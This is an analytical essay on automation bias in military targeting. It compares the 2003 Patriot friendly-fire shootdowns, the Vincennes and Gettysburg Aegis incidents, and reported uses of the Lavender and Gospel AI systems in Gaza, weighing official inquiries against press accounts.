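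The two shootdowns were eleven days apart, too short a time for a full inquiry, but the Army already had a relevant warning. An internal Army report, which Riggs quotes, found that a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion and that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait about them. Riggs himself saw false tracks at a headquarters in Kuwait before the war. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!", and the soldiers said afterwards that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

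### Was it automation bias?

The crew that shot down the Tornado made a commission error, but it is less clear that they trusted the software unreasonably. The students in Skitka's flight simulator had instruments on the same screen that contradicted the aid. The Patriot crew had no wider air picture, and when they checked the IFF they got no reply, which was consistent with the software's classification. An unbiased crew with the same information, rules and minute to decide might well have fired too.

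The missile symbol deserved much less trust than the Army had taught crews to give it. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the war's 30 days, against nine ballistic missile engagements. With some 60 Patriot units deployed, it estimated that units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were one million such observations and the software classified 99.999% of them correctly, it would still have produced ten false missile tracks, one more than the number of real missiles engaged. Riggs in fact reported hundreds of false tracks.

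Those numbers were a reason to double-check a missile symbol, but they don't show that a crew with perhaps a minute to live should have held its fire. If a symbol is right even half the time, ignoring it is very dangerous for the people the missile appears to be heading toward. The better remedy was to reduce the number of false symbols or give crews a faster way to check them.

The shooting down of the F/A-18 fits the usual account of automation bias even less well. Operators did believe a false track, but according to Hawley the tactical director never decided to fire. The director misunderstood what the system would do after an order to get ready. The soldiers also knew that Patriot could show false tracks, because they had seen them for weeks, but Riggs's sources told him that this one looked unlike any earlier one.

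The best evidence that individual judgment mattered comes from another battery, about 100 miles to the south, whose screens also showed White's wingman as a ballistic missile. Riggs's sources said that officers there had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data, and the second jet survived. Firing was therefore not inevitable with this kind of system, although the second crew was further from the supposed threat and had more time to check. The next day, the screens at the battery that had shot down White showed fifteen apparent missiles at once. Its officers had lost contact with headquarters and had authority to fire, but they held back because they no longer trusted the system.

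Automation bias better describes how the Army as an institution treated Patriot. Before the system entered service in 1984, Hawley and his colleagues argued that its automatic mode could not reliably handle ambiguous situations involving aircraft. The Army initially instructed units not to use it. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, crews needed automatic mode because ballistic missiles arrived too fast for manual control, and the Army became highly confident in it. Hawley warned about over-reliance in a 1992 paper, but the Army went on to reduce its crews' experience and training.

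Testing had also revealed faults before the war. The Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot twice targeted friendly aircraft in a joint exercise in March 2000. Ding cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre's finding that operational tests had shown Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army neither corrected the problem nor included it in operators' training, and so taught crews to trust the system where testers had found it unreliable. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that Mode 4 IFF, which had performed poorly in many exercises, had never received a robust fix.

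Ding traces these failures to the way the Pentagon buys software. Raytheon developed Patriot upgrades in a fixed sequence, and users did most of their evaluation only when the design was nearly finished and changes were expensive. Ding doubts that more experienced operators could have prevented many of the accidents, because they would have had so little time and information. This is persuasive for the Tornado but less so for the F/A-18, since another crew checked the data and held its fire. Ding also accepts that the ghost tracks would have been hard to discover during development. But by 2 April soldiers had been watching them for weeks, so every battery and pilot could have been warned without better software.

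### Discipline and changes

Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and nobody faced charges or discipline. In December 2004 its spokeswoman told The Washington Post that "no disciplinary action was warranted" over White's death either. But Hawley writes that an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to stop the engagement after launch. The Army may have rejected that advice, or the board may have given it after the spokeswoman spoke. Hawley thought a reprimand unjustified because the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

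The commander who reviewed the RAF inquiry recommended a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure on the Tornado. He also wanted every aircraft to complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, which might have exposed the fault before the Tornado reached Iraq. The Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations.

After White's death, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a battery to obtain that approval, so the rule in effect removed Patriot from combat. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that needed intercepting, so the restriction's effect on missile defence went untested. A similar restriction was still in force in 2017.

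The Defense Science Board recommended fixing Mode 4, improving the exchange of information between air-defence systems and giving operators more control. The Army later added oversight to engagement decisions and put incidents like those of 2003 into its training. It now teaches crews to question the system's classifications and shows them how. But Hawley reported in 2017 that the Army had not substantially lengthened the training, and that operators still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Tests of new Patriot software continued to produce incidents like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script.

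## Two shootdowns by Aegis cruisers, in 1988 and 2024

The crews of two Aegis cruisers, USS Vincennes in 1988 and USS Gettysburg in 2024, shot down aircraft that posed no threat to them. Aegis is the US Navy's counterpart to Patriot. Its radar tracks aircraft and missiles around the ship, its computers combine the radar data with IFF replies, and it guides missiles to their targets. Sailors run it from the ship's combat information centre. They can identify each track and fire by hand, or they can set rules under which software does some or all of this, including launching a missile unless someone stops it. Aegis also receives information over data links. The current one, Link 16, carries the positions of ships and aircraft, including the positions friendly jets report for themselves.

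### Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by airlines and the Iranian military. The scheduled flight to Dubai was running 27 minutes late. Seven minutes after take-off, two missiles from the Vincennes hit the plane, killing all 290 people aboard.

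Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry. His report, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's reports and testimony.

| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Mode 3, code 6760, throughout | Mode 2, code 1100, which the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
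| Height | 12,950 feet at launch, and climbing | 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | About 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Position | Inside its air corridor, about 3 nautical miles from the centre line | Veering off its route into an attack position |

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, intelligence reports had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, the year before.

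The report of an F-14 began with a Mode 2 IFF reply. When the sailor who supervised identification selected the airliner on his console, his IFF equipment started monitoring the area around the airport for replies. The supervisor had to move that area by hand to follow the aircraft, and he left it in place for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, so Fogarty thought that a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could have sent the reply. The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another member of the crew then labelled the airliner's track "F-14" on the large screen, although Aegis itself never matched a Mode 2 reply to that track.

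Less than a minute before launch, the sailor who coordinated tactical information began reporting that the aircraft was descending. He repeated this whenever the voice circuit was free, and by the end he was shouting. His own console would have shown the aircraft climbing steadily. A medical team that Fogarty called in suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone already convinced of a story unconsciously distorts the data to fit it. Fogarty also allowed for the simpler explanation that the sailor read out the aircraft's distance, which really was falling, and his listeners mistook it for height.

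The officer who advised the captain on air threats sat beside him, with a console that displayed the aircraft's height. He passed the reports on without looking at the console. He later explained that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable, and "had no reason to doubt them". The captain, Will Rogers, was concentrating on the gunboats. The large screen in front of him could show the "F-14" label but not a live height reading.

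One officer in the room jumped up and said that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. A sailor checked the airline timetable but found no matching flight. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this to the darkness, a difference in time zones and the airliner's late departure. Rogers held his fire at 20 nautical miles, against his adviser's recommendation, because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft, but he fired when it was about ten nautical miles away.

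USS Sides, a frigate about 18 nautical miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. Some of its crew identified the plane as an airliner, and its captain judged that it was no threat. He had correctly noted its altitude as 11,000 feet, but his decision was also easier because the aircraft was not heading for his ship.

### What the tapes changed

More than nine hours after the shootdown, the crew of the Vincennes was still reporting that it had destroyed a descending F-14, although the regional headquarters had by then learned that an Iran Air flight was overdue in Dubai. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, relied on similar information in the first public account, announcing that the aircraft had been diving, flying at more than 500 mph and outside its usual corridor. All three statements were wrong, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash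 Found Critically Inaccurate* reported when Fogarty's findings came out.

A courier took the tapes to a Navy laboratory in Virginia, which sent its first results on 8 and 9 July. The Defense Secretary approved Fogarty's report on 19 August, less than seven weeks after the shootdown. The public findings on the Patriot incidents took between 14 and 22 months.

Several sailors remembered seeing the same low altitude, and without the tapes their testimony might have been convincing. One recalled a reading of 7,800 feet and told investigators he could not get it out of his mind. According to the tapes, the airliner passed through 7,800 feet 33 seconds after the first missile struck, as it fell towards the sea. Fogarty concluded that a supervisor who remembered the figure had seen a real reading but remembered it as earlier than it was.

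The recordings preserved what operators at many consoles had selected, but not the actions of Rogers, his air-threat adviser or the ship's tactical action officer. Investigators therefore had to rely on testimony for what those three had looked at.

The senior officers who reviewed this evidence disagreed about how much the false reports had mattered. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought this report was unlikely to have been decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. He also argued that the crew would have treated an unidentified aircraft much like an F-14.

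### Objections to the official account

Fogarty found no negligence by anyone in the US Navy. He held that Iran shared responsibility for letting an airliner fly near a battle, and Crowe went further, holding Iran principally responsible. *Iran Air Flight 655* reports that the Iranian government maintains the United States shot the aircraft down recklessly after provoking Iranian forces, and that some analysts blamed Rogers for being too aggressive. Fogarty's evidence on Rogers's aggressiveness is mixed. Rogers was at first prepared to break off from the gunboats, and headquarters asked him to confirm that they were not leaving before it let him open fire. He replied that they were closing in. Fogarty accepted this, and also found that the boats had earlier fired on the ship's helicopter.

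Some of the report's findings are hard to reconcile with its conclusions. Crowe called the airliner's crew negligent for not answering radio warnings. But Fogarty found that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for, and that the pilot was probably too busy during the climb to monitor the distress frequency. Crowe also wrote that the ship's sensors had given no clear sign that the aircraft was not an F-14. That is true of any single reading, since military aircraft can also use Mode 3 and fly along civilian routes. It is less convincing when the readings are taken together, because a steady climb inside an air corridor, with a constant Mode 3 code and no Mode 2 reply on the track, looked much more like an airliner than an attack.

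The investigators were not independent either. Fogarty was Central Command's director of plans and policy, and the admiral who had approved Rogers's request to fire led a task force under the same command. Crowe, who reviewed the findings, had given the public the inaccurate first account. The crew of the Sides corroborated the tape analysis, and Fogarty's reconstruction of the flight is well supported. But the lack of independence is a reason to treat that reconstruction separately from his judgment that nobody was at fault.

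### Did the crew distrust Aegis?

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, by Kahn and colleagues, presents the Vincennes as a case of bias against automation. In their account, Aegis correctly identified a civilian aircraft and the crew failed to recognise the information. Crowe's review contradicts the first claim. He pointed out that Aegis had never been able to identify types of aircraft. It recorded an aircraft's height, speed and IFF code, and people had to work out what they meant.

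The second part also needs qualifying. The false F-14 report arose because the identification supervisor trusted an instrument reading that belonged to a different aircraft. The later error about altitude is closer to algorithm aversion, but the air-threat adviser believed his colleagues without checking the figure himself. Only the sailor who reported the descent may have seen the correct figure and disregarded it.

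Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and find a way to make the IFF listening area follow the selected aircraft. He also recommended a study of how stress affects crews on ships like the Vincennes.

### The Gettysburg and the returning jets

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the Gettysburg was in the Red Sea with the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The carrier's jets had just attacked Houthi forces in Yemen, who had responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the Americans expected. As the jets came back to land, the Gettysburg fired at two of them. The first missile destroyed an F/A-18F, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The second missed another F/A-18F by one or two plane lengths. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

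The aircrews understood what was happening before the ship's crew did. The crew of the first jet saw the missile rise and assumed it was meant for a drone, until it turned towards them. The second crew watched it explode and then saw another missile coming. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* recounts that their pilot accelerated and delayed ejecting for a moment, and that the missile's motor burned out before it reached them.

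The Navy published a redacted 152-page investigation in December 2025. According to Air Force Times, it found that distractions and an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and the IFF were working properly contributed to the error. Neither system had been reliable for weeks. On the night of the shootdown, Link 16 went down for about three hours. It came back more than two hours before the shots, so that outage cannot fully explain the error, but investigators found that the link had remained prone to failure.

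The IFF sometimes displayed old information, failed to show encrypted Mode 5 replies, or did not match replies to the tracks shared between ships. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) cites an account of the investigation in which the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average. A new shift had just taken over in the combat information centre and, according to The Washington Times (2025), did not know that the IFF was malfunctioning.

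Other sources of information were also weak. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and a radar aircraft overhead was having equipment trouble. The crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. When two jets appeared without a friendly identification, the ship's display showed them as "unknown", and the crew took them for cruise missiles.

An "unknown" label is weaker evidence of a threat when the IFF is working badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten friendly jets and one enemy missile are approaching. If the IFF identifies 99% of the jets, an average of 0.1 jets will be unidentified, so an unknown track has about a 91% chance of being the missile. If the IFF identifies only half of the jets, five will be unidentified and the chance falls to about 17%. A crew that doesn't know about the fault will keep treating the label as strong evidence.

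The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that no mechanical failure contributed to the shootdown, but also describes the IFF and radar problems. The investigation, as quoted by TWZ, lists the condition of the IFF and Link 16 among its reasons for faulting the decision to fire. A Navy official told reporters that the IFF problem also affected other ships. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

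The equipment was only part of the problem. The Gettysburg was in charge of the carrier group's air defence but had spent seven of the previous 45 days with the group. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut their joint training from a planned ten days to two. The cruiser's crew took no part in planning that night's strikes, and the sailors on watch did not understand when the jets would return or by what route.

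### Almost five minutes without an order

The carrier group's staff had signs of the mistake almost at once. Its legal officer noticed friendly markings on a track that others had identified as an anti-ship missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." But the battle watch captain, who oversaw the fight for the group, did not order a ceasefire until almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. TWZ also reports that the Gettysburg's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

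The two missiles were fired about a minute apart, so an order after two minutes would have been too late for the second jet. Investigators still concluded that the admiral commanding the group should have prevented the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). They found that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the incident but did not challenge the error forcefully. This finding is easier to accept for the first shot, since the faults had been known for weeks, than for the second, which left about a minute to recognise the mistake and get an order through. The delay also left the third jet exposed, because the ship was still free to fire.

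### Opposite mistakes about the equipment

The Gettysburg shootdown is a clearer case of automation bias than the Vincennes shootdown. The Gettysburg's identification equipment was unreliable, but the crew trusted it when it showed no friendly signal. On the Vincennes, the people advising the captain relied on what they heard from each other instead of the ship's accurate data on the airliner's height.

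Because of this difference, training crews to trust the system more might have saved the airliner but would have made the Gettysburg's error more likely. Training them to trust it less would have encouraged the Vincennes crew to keep believing each other. Someone on the Vincennes needed to check an alarming spoken report against a console, and the Gettysburg's new shift needed to be told that the IFF was faulty and that friendly jets were still in the air.

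In both cases the crew decided early that it was facing an enemy. The Vincennes crew then took even the aircraft's silence on the radio as a sign that it was hostile. Officers on the Gettysburg fired despite having what the investigation called "multiple data points" indicating friendly aircraft.

### How the Navy judged the two captains

Rogers faced no discipline. Crist issued a letter of censure to Rogers's air-threat adviser for failing to make sure the information he passed on was accurate. But Crowe recommended withdrawing the letter and the Defense Secretary agreed, so nobody was reprimanded.

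The Gettysburg investigation was much harsher. It concluded that the decision of the commanding officer, Captain Justin Hodges, to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". It is unclear whether the Navy dismissed him. Air Force Times and TWZ write that the Navy relieved him about a month later, but "relieved" can mean either a dismissal or a routine handover. The Washington Times reports that he left after a standard two-year tour and that the redacted report does not say whether the Navy fired him for cause.

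Officials refused to name the others they had held accountable or to describe the penalties in individual cases. The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'* reports that one official told reporters the measures ranged from making sailors requalify for their posts to procedures under military law. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who approved the investigation as fleet commander, blamed himself in writing for failing to assess how much risk had built up in the group.

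The two inquiries also judged the captains by different standards, which is a major reason why Rogers was cleared and Hodges was blamed. Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he used, much of which was false. The later investigation measured Hodges's decision against "the totality of information available" to him. Rogers would have had a much weaker defence under that standard, because the correct height was on a console within reach of his adviser. Hodges's crew believed that the tracks were missiles and could not help him see otherwise, so his defence would have been stronger under Fogarty's standard. There are still grounds for treating Hodges more severely, since Rogers had under four minutes from first hearing of the aircraft and was fighting gunboats at the same time, while the faults on Hodges's ship had been present for weeks.

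### The Army's way and the Navy's way

Kahn and colleagues use Patriot and Aegis to argue that two organisations can run similar machines very differently. The Army's official guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode. The Navy preferred human decisions and assigned several qualified sailors to identify a track, which they could do even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues call the Army's approach a bias towards the system and the Navy's a bias towards the human.

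Their paper came out in November 2024, a month before the Gettysburg fired on its own side's jets. The shootdown is consistent with the contrast in how the two services assign decisions, because Hodges himself decided to shoot and the investigation blamed him and his crew for it. But it weakens the idea that the Navy's approach makes sailors sceptical of their equipment, since people can make every decision themselves and still trust the data too much.

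Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 training manual as evidence of the Navy's scepticism. The manual warned that IFF equipment might be malfunctioning and advised sailors to send aircraft to look at a contact that gave no reply. It appeared three years after the Vincennes incident, so it is weak evidence of what that crew had learned. It also told sailors that if time was short and no correct reply came, they "must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew following that rule on the Gettysburg could have fired on a friendly jet even if they had remembered the warning.

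Kahn and colleagues' broader conclusion, that neither approach removes the risk of accidents, looks stronger after the Gettysburg shootdown. Which approach is safer remains unknown, because two Patriot shootdowns and two Aegis ones are too few to compare, especially without a count of how often each service's crews faced a similar decision and got it right.

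## Lavender in Gaza and the difference between over-trust and policy

The Patriot and Aegis crews had a few minutes at most to judge something that seemed to be attacking them. Most of the Israeli intelligence officers who selected targets in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 faced no such threat. They worked through lists of people and buildings, and how long they could spend on each depended largely on how many targets their superiors wanted.

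Two AI systems helped to fill those lists. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, marks buildings and other structures. According to a Washington Post investigation of December 2024, analysts use it to search intercepted communications, satellite images and social media for signs of tunnels, rockets and other military sites. A former chief of staff said analysts had previously found about 50 new targets a year in Gaza, and that the system produced 100 a day. By 2 November 2023, the military had announced that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets.

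Lavender is an Israeli military AI program that marks people as suspected militants. The public first learned of it from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which the journalist Yuval Abraham published that April with the Hebrew site Local Call. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting. They said that Lavender had learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones could raise the rating. Anyone above a chosen threshold became a potential target. Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked person entered the family home, where the air force could bomb them.

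### What the six officers described

Before the war, the army reserved this kind of strike for senior commanders, and officers checked each name at length. After 7 October, it decided to target every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever their rank. There were too many names to check that way, so the army turned to Lavender.

At first, officers used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved sweeping use of the list. Officers said they no longer had to examine the underlying intelligence and were in effect supposed to treat a marking as an order. For junior targets, the only remaining identity check was whether the person was male, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks.

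The 20-second figure comes from one senior officer, B., who was describing how long he personally spent on that check, often by listening to a voice. An assessment of the likely civilian deaths followed. Later accounts have made the figure sound more general. The Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber gives 20 seconds as the Israeli army's average in *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu*, a hostile article whose headline calls the army genocidal.

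B. said the figure of 37,000 people was the peak, and that the number changed constantly with the definition of a Hamas operative. On days with too few targets, officers lowered the threshold, and the software began to mark police and civil defence workers.

The officers disagreed about how long the army used the list in this way. One said that mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. Another said that everyone Lavender had marked went into the tracking system a few weeks into the war. If the first officer is right, the bombing was ending about when the army approved sweeping use of Lavender. Nobody outside the military knows how many strikes followed a 20-second check.

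### The arithmetic

Reviewing 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Ten officers could finish in less than 21 hours each. A three-minute review of every name would take 1,850 hours, and a five-hour review would take 185,000 hours.

The Washington Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the targeting centre around the clock. If all of them had reviewed names, three minutes per name would have taken each soldier about six hours in total. At five hours per name, the review would have taken them 51 days of twelve-hour shifts. The army therefore had enough staff to look briefly at the evidence on everyone, but not to conduct full inquiries at the pace its commanders wanted.

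If one marking in ten was wrong and officers accepted all 37,000, they would have approved about 3,700 people by mistake. This is not an estimate of deaths, because there is no evidence that the army struck everyone on the list. The figure is also imprecise, since if the sample contained 300 people, sampling error alone means the true error rate could be about 7% to 13%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.

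The threshold for marking someone as a militant matters more than the sampling error. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) explains that a strict threshold marks few civilians but misses many militants, while a looser one marks more of both. Wolf uses the Lavender report as an illustration without vouching for its accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an armed group has 30,000 members. A strict threshold marks 15,000 of them and 150 civilians, an error rate of 1%. A looser one marks 27,000 members and 3,000 civilians, an error rate of 10%. Of the 14,850 people added by the looser threshold, 2,850 are civilians, or 19%. A commander who hears only that the list is 90% accurate will not know that the error rate among the added names is nearly twice that of the whole list.

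If the army tested Lavender at one threshold and then used a lower one, the reported 90% accuracy would be too high for the longer list. That figure also depends on what the testers counted as correct. Hamas governed Gaza and employed civilians, and an officer who had worked with Lavender's developers said their examples of "Hamas operatives" included civil defence workers.

Officers could not detect a wrongly marked man by checking that the target was male. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. Officers could have caught some of these mistakes by comparing recent calls or photographs with the person's file, but that would have taken longer than recognising a male voice.

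### The military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian in April 2024. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said it was not a list of people cleared for attack.

A longer IDF account (2024, updated October 2026) sets out the required procedure. An analyst must independently examine the basis for any suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Neither Lavender nor the Gospel may be the sole basis for identifying a target. The IDF also says it assesses the expected civilian harm of each strike individually.

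In much of this denial, the IDF rejects a claim that the six officers did not make. It says it is completely false that the systems select targets autonomously, but the officers had described people approving the targets after very little checking. The IDF also describes what its rules require without addressing whether units under pressure departed from them or commanders relaxed them.

The claim that Lavender does not predict who is a militant is harder to accept. Three people familiar with the systems told the Washington Post that it scores how likely a person is to belong to an armed group. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli colonel described software that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his unit ranked the results and set a threshold, but stressed that people made the final decisions.

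### What the Washington Post found

The Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, and its findings support parts of both accounts. Analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet recommendations from the Gospel and Lavender. This contradicts the idea that 20 seconds was normal throughout the army.

But the Post also found that the army had loosened its checks. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a prediction from Lavender. According to two people, the army cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people without confirming the predictions. Another person said that at certain times the army required confirmation only that the target was male, as the officers had told +972 Magazine.

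Kahn and colleagues, in a footnote to their West Point study, cite the Post's article as evidence that the early picture of decisions within seconds was "likely incorrect". This conclusion is too strong, because although the article shows that longer reviews took place, it also supports the claim that some officers checked only a target's sex. Practice probably varied between units and changed during the war.

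### Bias or orders?

More importantly, according to the same footnote, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had accepted. Kahn and colleagues treat over-trust as human error unless procedures tell operators to follow the software without thinking critically. An officer who is required to examine the evidence and has time to, but approves the software's suggestion without doing so, is showing automation bias. If a commander has ordered that officer to check only the target's sex, a wrong approval may simply result from following the order.

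The six officers mostly described orders. One said there was no "zero-error" policy and that the army treated mistakes statistically. Another argued that a junior militant was not worth an officer's time, so the army should accept the risk of attacking the wrong person. On this account, commanders knew roughly how often Lavender was wrong and decided the error rate was acceptable. Better training in automation bias would have changed little, because officers who distrusted the software still had no duty to investigate, and their superiors were shouting for more targets.

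The Post describes a similar rule for estimating whether people were at home. Analysts in one unit counted the phones connecting to a nearby cell tower and divided the implied number of people by the district's estimated population. If the result for a building was 25% or less, the software showed a green light and the analysts could refer the building to a commander. The soldier who described the method objected that it missed children without phones and people whose batteries had died. An analyst could therefore have followed the formula correctly and still referred a building full of people.

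But over-trust and policy partly overlap. B. said that officers at first checked the machine's output for mistakes, and stopped after seeing that it was usually right. Complacency develops the same way in the laboratory, but here the habit became the protocol. Commanders can also over-trust a system. If they lowered the threshold and still relied on a 90% result without testing again, they may have accepted far more errors than they realised. Automation bias higher up the chain would then have produced the policy.

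Individual officers also made choices nobody had ordered. One told +972 Magazine that he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He later thought this was a serious decision for someone at his level to make. His superiors had created the pressure and left him free to act on it, but he chose to add the names.

Some arguments favor the statistical approach. B. trusted it more than the judgment of a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and Wolf points out that software does not necessarily make more mistakes than people. A fair comparison would require the error rate of human analysts working on the same names under the same pressure, which neither the military nor its critics have published. Even if the software made fewer errors, people would still have made the decision to bomb tens of thousands of junior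 militants at home.

The army's reported limit on civilian deaths may have mattered more than Lavender's errors. Two officers said the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. In ten such strikes, an error rate of 10% means one wrongly identified target, while the reported limit would have permitted 150 to 200 other civilian deaths. The IDF denies applying limits by category. If the officers are right, a perfect check of each target's identity would not have prevented most of the permitted harm.

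### What would settle the question

To find out which part of the process failed in a particular strike, investigators would need both the orders in force that day and a record of what the officer did, because either one alone could mislead them. If 10% of the names on a list are wrong, careful reviewers should reject about 100 in every 1,000. A unit that rejected five was missing most of the errors, but investigators could not tell from that count whether its officers had neglected their instructions or followed them.

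| Record | Would suggest individual over-trust | Would suggest policy |
|---|---|---|
| Review instructions | Officers had to examine the evidence | Officers had to confirm only the target's sex |
| Time per review | Some officers spent far less than others under the same orders | The whole unit's times fell after a new order |
| Files opened | Officers ignored evidence they had to read | Officers had no duty or time to open the files |
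| Threshold history | Commanders set a level that depended on careful review | Commanders lowered it knowing that errors would rise |

None of these records is public for any strike involving Lavender. The IDF summarises its procedure but does not say how closely each unit followed it. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* reports that the organisation sent the military detailed questions in May 2024 and received no reply. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems. Even the commander may have lacked some of this information, since former officials told the Post that intelligence reports to senior commanders did not distinguish an algorithm's findings from those of human sources.

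Disclosures since then have revealed more about the technology than about human review of targets. AP (2025) obtained internal company data showing that the Israeli military's use of AI tools from Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2024 was nearly 200 times higher than before the week leading up to the October attack. The data don't show how carefully anyone checked targets.

In a 2026 interview, *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“*, the legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak argue that the threshold builds harm to civilians into Lavender's use. Rehak says that the software relies on positive-unlabeled learning, which trains on known examples of one group and many unclassified people. Without confirmed civilians to test against, developers would find it hard to measure how often the software marks civilians. This makes the army's manual sample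 more important, but the army has not published it. The interview also mentions *Naza*, a 2026 documentary with testimony from Israeli soldiers. Abraham co-directed the film, so it is not fully independent of his earlier report.

Later checks may not reveal the mistakes either. TRT Haber, citing a newer investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, reports that the army recorded as terrorists all those killed after being marked as such. If so, a wrongly marked man would appear in the records as a success. The same article says the military had examined about 150 cases by August 2026, out of tens of thousands of attacks. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) notes that Israel has never officially accepted that it killed a civilian in an AI-assisted strike.

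## Two cases in which the use of AI was missing from the record

The Israeli military and its critics disagree about how much officers relied on Lavender but agree that they used it. In two American cases, people who needed to know whether AI had played a part could not tell from the records they had. One was an airstrike in Iraq in 2024 that killed a student, and the other was an intelligence report in 2026 that nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship.

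### The strike on al-Qaim

In late January 2024, a drone attack on a US base in Jordan killed three American troops. On the night of 2 February, the United States retaliated against Iranian forces and allied militias in Iraq and Syria. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said it had struck more than 85 targets with over 125 precision munitions. Some of the munitions hit al-Sikak, a district of the Iraqi town of al-Qaim. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, notes in its casualty file that local people told Reuters al-Sikak was a residential area where armed groups stored large amounts of weapons.

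Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, heard the noise overhead and stepped out of his home. A missile destroyed a parked car a few metres away and killed him. His brother told Airwars and The Independent, for their joint investigation *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026), that the family needed two days to gather his remains.

American officials commented on the strike, or on that night's attacks as a whole, several times over the next two years.

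| Date | Who | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Central Command's chief technology officer | Maven had helped to find the night's targets |
| Late 2024 | US military | The strike had "more likely than not" killed two civilians |
| January 2025 | Air Force chief of staff, writing to the family | Condolences, with nothing about the circumstances |
| July 2025 | Pentagon, in its annual casualty report | The strike had killed one man |
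| March 2026 | Central Command spokesperson | There was "no indication" that anyone had used AI in the targeting |
| March 2026 | Central Command spokesperson, in a further reply | There was "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those the technology officer had described |

The technology officer, Schuyler Moore, told Bloomberg that "we've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats". This quote does not show that Maven found every target that night. An unnamed official had said that US forces hit a few "dynamic targets", which appeared only after the mission began. Maven may therefore have helped select the target in al-Qaim, or analysts may have found it another way.

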